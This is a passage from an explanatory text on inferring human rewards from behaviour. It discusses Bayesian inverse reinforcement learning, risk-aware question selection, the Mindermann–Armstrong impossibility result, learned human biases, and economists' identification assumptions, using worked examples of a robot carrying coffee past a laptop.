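A related check is whether the learner's 90% intervals contain the right answer 90% of the time. On 100 small simulated grids, QVIRL's intervals contained 90.1% of the true rewards and 91.3% of the expert's action probabilities. Those of an older approximation, AVRIL, contained only 52.1% and 72.7%. This is strong evidence that QVIRL calculates the posterior well, but the test can't show whether the prior would suit real people, because the researchers drew the true rewards from a Gaussian and gave the learner a Gaussian prior. Nobody knows the true rewards of real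 people, so with them designers can only test predictions of behaviour.

**Comparing marginal likelihoods.** The marginal likelihood is the same $P(D)$ as before, but now the designer compares it between two complete models. Model A lists the laptop goal and the shortest way, and model B adds the body goal. The person gives one demonstration at the original table and one with the laptop moved. The second path has probability 0.6 under the body goal and 0.1 under each of the others. With equal priors within each model,

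$$P(D\mid A)=\tfrac12(0.6\times0.1+0.1\times0.1)=0.035$$

$$P(D\mid B)=\tfrac13(0.6\times0.1+0.6\times0.6+0.1\times0.1)=0.143$$

The data favour model B by about 4 to 1, and a second demonstration with the laptop moved raises the ratio to 21 to 1. The comparison also penalises adding needless goals, because a goal that never explains anything takes prior probability from goals that do.

But the model with the higher marginal likelihood may only be the better of two bad models, just as the posterior can favour the best of several bad goals. This comparison also depends on how widely each prior spreads its probability. Making a Gaussian prior ten times as wide can reduce the marginal likelihood by a factor of about ten per weight, even when the data are so informative that the posterior hardly changes.

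A designer can refit the model under several priors and see which conclusions change. In the original coffee example, changing the priors nearly doubled the laptop's posterior, while "take the shortest way" stayed unlikely. This shows the designer that the choice between the laptop and body hypotheses depends on the prior, and which new demonstration would help distinguish them. The designer can also compare the resulting behaviour, which may hardly change.

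Refitting with different priors can show that a conclusion depends on the prior, but not which prior is right. If every prior gives the true goal a probability of zero, all the fits can give the same wrong answer.

### Choosing demonstrations and acting cautiously

A posterior can at least help the learner decide what to ask and which risks to avoid. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) estimate how much a person might lose if a robot follows a given policy. They draw many rewards from the posterior and, for each one, calculate how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that reward. With 1,000 independent draws, the 961st smallest loss is an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the 95th percentile of the policy's loss under the posterior. They suggest that a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients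 could ask for more demonstrations until this bound is low enough.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses a similar calculation to choose which questions to ask. For example, someone who puts a vase in the middle of a table might want it in the centre, above a cup or anywhere on the table. The robot finds the situation where its current plan risks the greatest loss, asks what to do there, updates the posterior and repeats until the greatest risk falls below a threshold. In simulated grids, this reduced losses faster than asking about random situations. It also avoided pointless questions, such as how to get around a bad square that every route has to cross.

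QVIRL makes this possible in larger environments. In a simulated lunar landing, it began with one demonstration and chose starting points for further short demonstrations from 100 options. It learned much faster than with random starting points, whether it chose them to minimise risk in this way or to maximise the expected information about the reward.

The learner can also use the posterior to act cautiously, by choosing the policy with the best average result over the worst tenth of the possible rewards. The table shows the results on the 100 simulated grids, where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 on the true reward. ValueWalk is a slower method that samples from the posterior almost exactly.

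| Policy | Score on the true reward | Average over the worst tenth of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, best on average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, best on average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| Best for the true reward | 100.0 | −4.1 |

Caution made little difference here, since the gains in the last column are no larger than the standard errors. The last row is more surprising. The expert had visited at most 25 of the 64 squares, so the posterior allowed for bad rewards in many of the others. The truly best policy crosses those squares freely, so it looks risky under the posterior even though the squares are safe.

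All these methods still assume that the hypothesis space is correct, and the two papers by Brown and his colleagues also use a uniform prior without testing others. Suppose the learner is sure that the person is protecting the laptop, and its hypotheses don't include protecting the person's body. Every reward it draws from the posterior gives body distance a weight of zero, so a plan that carries hot coffee past the person's chest has no estimated loss. The bound is low, so the robot stops asking questions, and even a cautious planner finds no risk in the plan.

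More demonstrations don't necessarily help either. Villin and colleagues prove a bound in which the extra error from a wrong human model remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects.

A designer can reduce the risk by also requesting demonstrations that are expected to be uninformative under the posterior. For example, if the learner assigns all probability to the laptop goal, the expected information gain from a demonstration with the laptop at the far end of the table is zero. If the person still holds the cup well away from their body, $\beta$ will drop under the laptop goal, which may reveal that the learner's list is incomplete.

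## Which wrong assumptions leave no trace in behaviour?

A wrong assumption about how a person plans leaves no trace in behaviour when a wrong reward function compensates for it. A model with both errors can predict everything the person does and still give a robot the opposite of the person's goals. No amount of observed behaviour can rule out such a model without an assumption from outside the data, for example that people usually pursue what they want.

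### One choice, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) calls the link from a person's reward function to their behaviour a planner. The planner is the human model, except that the learner isn't given it in advance. The planner $p$ turns the reward function $R$ into the policy $\pi$, written $p(R)=\pi$, and the learner observes only $\pi$.

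Suppose a person carrying coffee can go around a laptop or over it, and always goes around. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit this perfectly:

| The person's planner | Reward for going around | Reward for going over | What a robot maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does whatever earns the most | 1 | −1 | Go around |
| Does whatever earns the least | −1 | 1 | Go over |
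| Goes around whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

Every reward function fits every policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy.

More demonstrations can't expose these wrong assumptions, since Mindermann and Armstrong's result holds even when the learner knows what the person would do in every state. Watching the person under different dynamics doesn't expose them either. It resolves much of the ambiguity when the learner knows the human model, but someone who always does the opposite of what they want behaves, in every environment, just like someone who has the opposite goals and pursues them.

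A robot that assumes nothing about the planner can't guarantee a small loss. In the example, going around the laptop loses 2 points if the person wants the cup to go over it, and deciding by coin toss loses 1 point on average whichever goal is true. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general result that, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function.

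### Does simplicity help?

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by description length, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability. Their argument against this remedy has five steps:

1. Any pair that fits can produce the policy with one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". The policy's description is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the shortest pair.
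2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores a reward of zero, or a planner that maximises a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few bits of the shortest pair.
4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward turns the intended pair into one with opposite goals and about the same length.
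5. The intended pair is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it also specifies which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

The first four steps hold in any programming language where these conversions are short. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for the fifth without proving it. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A pair whose planner ignores the reward has to specify only the prices people would pay. The intended pair must also specify what they would have paid without the irrelevant digits. If this takes 100 extra bits, the prior makes the intended pair $2^{100}$ times less probable, and observing more behaviour cannot correct this because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

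The fifth step is the weakest. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by pointing out that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and that nobody has found a simple way to extract goals from behaviour. This suggests that the intended pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If people have goals and plan for them, a program that does the same could be the shortest description of their behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus extra instructions. If those instructions took 10 bits, each degenerate pair would be about 1,000 times less probable than the intended one.

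The fourth step is more convincing, since a program that minimises a number is no longer than one that maximises it. A designer can rule out the reversed pair by assuming that people tend to get more of what they want. But this is an assumption about the planner, and it doesn't rule out subtler alternatives.

Suppose the person goes around the laptop when calm and over it when rushed. Perhaps she always wants to protect the laptop but gets careless in a hurry, or perhaps she cares more about speed when she is late. The first explanation puts the condition "when rushed" in the planner, and the second puts it in the reward. Each needs the condition only once, so description length gives little reason to prefer either. A robot helping her when she is rushed would have to choose between them.

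Description length also depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that a suitably odd language could express the intended pair as a single symbol. More realistically, a language with built-in terms for forgetting, temptation and failing to notice would make common human mistakes short to describe, so choosing that language would amount to choosing a prior about people.

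Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* sketches a proof that counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three simplest degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them.

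### Two reasonable models, two answers

The competing planners can also be plausible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two models of someone still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. In the "no-regret" model, the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. In the other, the viewer chooses Boltzmann-rationally, using estimates that approach the true rewards.

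Suppose a viewer chooses thrillers 80% of the time and documentaries 20% of the time indefinitely. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann model implies that thrillers are better by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. The no-regret model implies that the two are equally good, because if one were better, continuing to choose the other so often would keep the average shortfall above zero.

The paper proves that the choice of model also limits what a learner can find out. With a no-regret viewer, a learner can do nearly as well as the viewer by copying their latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better one film is than another. With a Boltzmann-rational viewer, a learner can work out the rewards from how often the viewer chooses each film, provided it knows $\beta$ and the sum of all the rewards.

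### Predicting well with the wrong values

Mindermann and Armstrong's pairs predict behaviour equally well. In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans pointed out that a model with the wrong values can predict behaviour better than one with the right values, if the model with the right values is slightly wrong about how the person pursues them.

Their example is someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. Say that she studies a dull subject every day and then takes an exam. One model assumes that she enjoys studying, and the other that she wants to pass the exam but takes an average of 7% of days off. With invented probabilities, they compare as follows:

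| Model | Probability of each day of study | Probability of taking the exam | Log-likelihood of all 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys studying | 0.99 | 0.01 | −5.6 |
| Wants to pass | 0.93 | 0.93 | −7.3 |

With equal priors, the learner favours "enjoys studying" by about 5 to 1. It would favour the correct goal if the model for that goal expected her to take off fewer than about 5% of days. That model slightly underestimates her diligence, and over 99 days this small error outweighs the failure of "enjoys studying" to predict the one day that mattered to her. A robot that reached the wrong conclusion might find more dull exercises for her and let her miss the exam.

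Steinhardt and Evans doubt that the details of her studying, such as which topics she revises, would always reveal the exam, though they accept that it is reasonable to expect this. They note that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on the tree structure of sentences, even though linguists had good reason to believe that sentences have this structure. The data may also leave out the day of the exam, as when a website records someone reading course notes every evening but doesn't record the exam.

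They also ran the calculation for Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. She loses 1 point by doing the work. After she had put it off for six days, a learner that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 point to her. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned almost to its starting value, because it now treated the whole sequence as noise. A learner that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

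Knowing what Alice would do in every situation would help with this problem, because her behaviour under other deadlines would show that she procrastinates. It would not help with the reversed or goal-free pairs.

### Learning people's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network is trained, the learner can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the policy matches the person's behaviour.

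They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Because this doesn't exclude the reversed pair, they added one of two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards.** The learner knows what the person wanted in 7,000 tasks, trains the planner on those and then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **Near-rationality.** The learner first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

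The tests used random 14-by-14 grids and 12 simulated demonstrators. Six were an optimal demonstrator, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one and two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the available reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward. The last column shows how often the learner predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

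| How the learner got its planner | Reward earned, all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
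| Assumed near-optimal, calculated exactly | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The last two rows illustrate the impossibility result. The learner with neither assumption predicted actions best but recovered almost nothing of the goal. Its reward score was 2.6% for every kind of demonstrator, which suggests that the rewards it inferred depended little on the demonstrations. The exact planner recovered the optimal demonstrator's goal best, even though its action predictions were the worst. Prediction accuracy was low throughout, partly because many squares have several equally good actions. Testing predictions in new situations can expose a missing feature, but using that test to choose a reward here would have led to the worst one.

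Learning the planner did modestly better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, raising the score from 79.7% to between 86% and 90%. Shah and colleagues concluded that using an approximate neural planner lost more than this gain. That is true for the six demonstrators without random noise, on which the exact planner averaged about 96%. But the exact planner did so badly on some of the noisy demonstrators that its overall average was lower than that of either learned planner.

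Every demonstrator was simulated, so the known rewards were certainly right. A researcher could assign goals to real people, for instance by paying them to reach a particular square. The learner would then rely on people making the same mistakes with their own goals as with assigned ones. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a shared planner strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

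### Training on behaviour with known goals

*Supervised Reward Inference* leaves out the planner. It trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. The behaviour can be arbitrarily irrational, as long as new people behave like those in the training data.

The paper proves that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the output approaches the average reward under the correct posterior. The training data therefore supply both the prior and the human model. Suppose that 95% of the people in the data who went around the laptop wanted to protect it (a reward of 1 for going around) and 5% wanted the opposite (−1). The network will predict a reward of 0.9 for going around. If the mixture is different among the robot's actual users, the prediction will be wrong, and watching them go around the laptop won't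 reveal the error.

In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where it should put an object, without picking the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The method also worked well when the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, even the mirror image of the goal, because the network had learned from the labels how the wrong place related to the goal.

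On the grids that Shah and colleagues designed, this approach matched or beat their method with known rewards for all 12 demonstrators. But harder tasks needed many labels. When the arm circled a wrong position in the pick-and-place task, the distance closed fell from 78% to 50% as the number of training tasks was reduced from 1,280 to 80, even with 10,000 labelled states per task.

The labels came from a simulator. Researchers could get similar labels from people by assigning them goals, but this would not produce labels for what those people want from their lives, where the ambiguity matters most.

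### What economists assume

Economists have worked for decades on the same problem, trying to separate what people want from what they believe and how much they discount the future. Rawat and Rust describe several assumptions that let economists do this.

**Normalisation.** The researcher fixes the reward of one action in each state, often at zero. In a model where people choose Boltzmann-rationally and the researcher knows their beliefs and discount factor, this is exactly enough to determine all the other rewards. But if the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions. In an extreme example, the researcher sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often people choose it, which always fits their behaviour.

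Suppose people can retire now or work one more year and then retire, and 73% choose to work. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\beta = 1$. If the year's work is worth $r$ and retirement is worth $x$, then 73% implies $r + 0.9x - x = 1$. An economist who sets $x = 0$ concludes $r = 1$. If retirement is really worth 10, then $r = 2$.

Both versions fit today's behaviour. Suppose that anyone who keeps working has a 20% chance of losing their pension, which would make retirement worth nothing. With $x = 0$, the model predicts no change. With $x = 10$, the advantage of working becomes $2 + 0.9\times0.8\times10 - 10 = -0.8$, and the model predicts that only 31% of people keep working.

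**Rational expectations** is the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If a mistake comes from a false belief, a researcher who makes this assumption will attribute it to preferences. Sometimes the researcher can instead assume the preferences and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis that assumed servers want to win the game, inferred their beliefs about where to serve, and attributed their suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Assuming that goal is plausible for professional tennis, but few everyday activities have such an obvious one.

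To use an **exclusion restriction**, the researcher finds something that affects the future value of a choice but not its immediate value. Suppose a café gives a free drink tomorrow to anyone who fills a loyalty card today. A nearly full card doesn't change the taste of today's coffee, so any extra purchases should show how much people care about tomorrow. If the free drink will be worth 2.5 points and the nearly full card raises the log-odds of buying by 2, the discount factor is 2/2.5, or 0.8.

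Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that such a restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to one, and that behaviour can contradict the restriction. In the café, a rise of more than 2.5 would require a discount factor above 1, so something in the model would have to be wrong. But a rise of 2 could also come from a discount factor of 0.6 and half a point of pleasure in completing the card, and these purchases would not reveal the error.

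Variants of this idea separate other unknowns. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses restrictions in more than one period to distinguish ordinary discounting from an extra preference for the present. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes how an exclusion restriction can test whether firms have accurate beliefs. One application found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were inaccurate, and assuming they were accurate made competition look less important than it was. But recovering both beliefs and payoffs also required reliable estimates of the beliefs at two points.

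*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) infers what someone believes about one thing from what they believe about something related. It compares this with instrumental variables, a standard statistical technique that replaces an awkward assumption with one that is easier to justify. Most of these methods make the same kind of replacement.

Economists can check some assumptions with field experiments. Rawat and Rust cite studies in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted a treatment group's behaviour. Such a test could reveal the mistake about retirement, because the two versions predict different responses to the pension risk, but it could not reveal a reversed pair, which predicts the same behaviour as the original under every treatment.

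### Value judgements or psychology?

Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing assumptions "normative". They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. On this view, calling an action a mistake is partly a judgement about which of a person's inclinations deserve respect. They cite evidence that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people sometimes changed their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

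The opposing view is that psychologists can test many of these assumptions, such as whether rushed people overlook laptops. The poker appendix in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* partly supports this view. Alice calls a bet against Bob, either because her cards are good and she wants his money, or because his confidence makes her expect to lose and she wants to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but she calculates her chances from the cards in the first and from Bob's manner in the second. Anyone who could examine her reasoning might discover her goal, provided they could tell what each part of it represents.

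Without access to someone's reasoning, a researcher has at least three ways to investigate whether the woman who carries coffee over the laptop in a hurry is making a mistake:

- Ask her what she wants. This is the easiest check, but her answer is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires the assumption that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.
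- Assign her the goal of protecting the laptop, with a payment if it stays dry, and then hurry her. If she still goes over it, haste probably makes her careless. If she goes around, she may care more about speed when nobody is paying her.
- Ask whether she regrets it afterwards. Regret after a spill is weak evidence, since people also regret reasonable risks that turn out badly. Regret when nothing spilled would be more convincing.

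None of these is conclusive, because for any set of answers, some strange planner could have produced it. But they are useful if we accept that people usually mean what they say and try to earn what they are offered. Those assumptions are much less controversial than a complete theory of human rationality, and psychologists can investigate when they fail.

The psychological view therefore seems right about most everyday mistakes, which involve missing information or poor attention. If a reminder about the laptop makes the woman go around it, the simplest explanation is that she had forgotten it was there. The normative view is right about a smaller set of cases. She might remember the laptop and understand the risk, but still go over it whenever she is late and wish when calm that she wouldn't. An experiment could then measure both preferences, but it couldn't settle which one the robot should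 follow.
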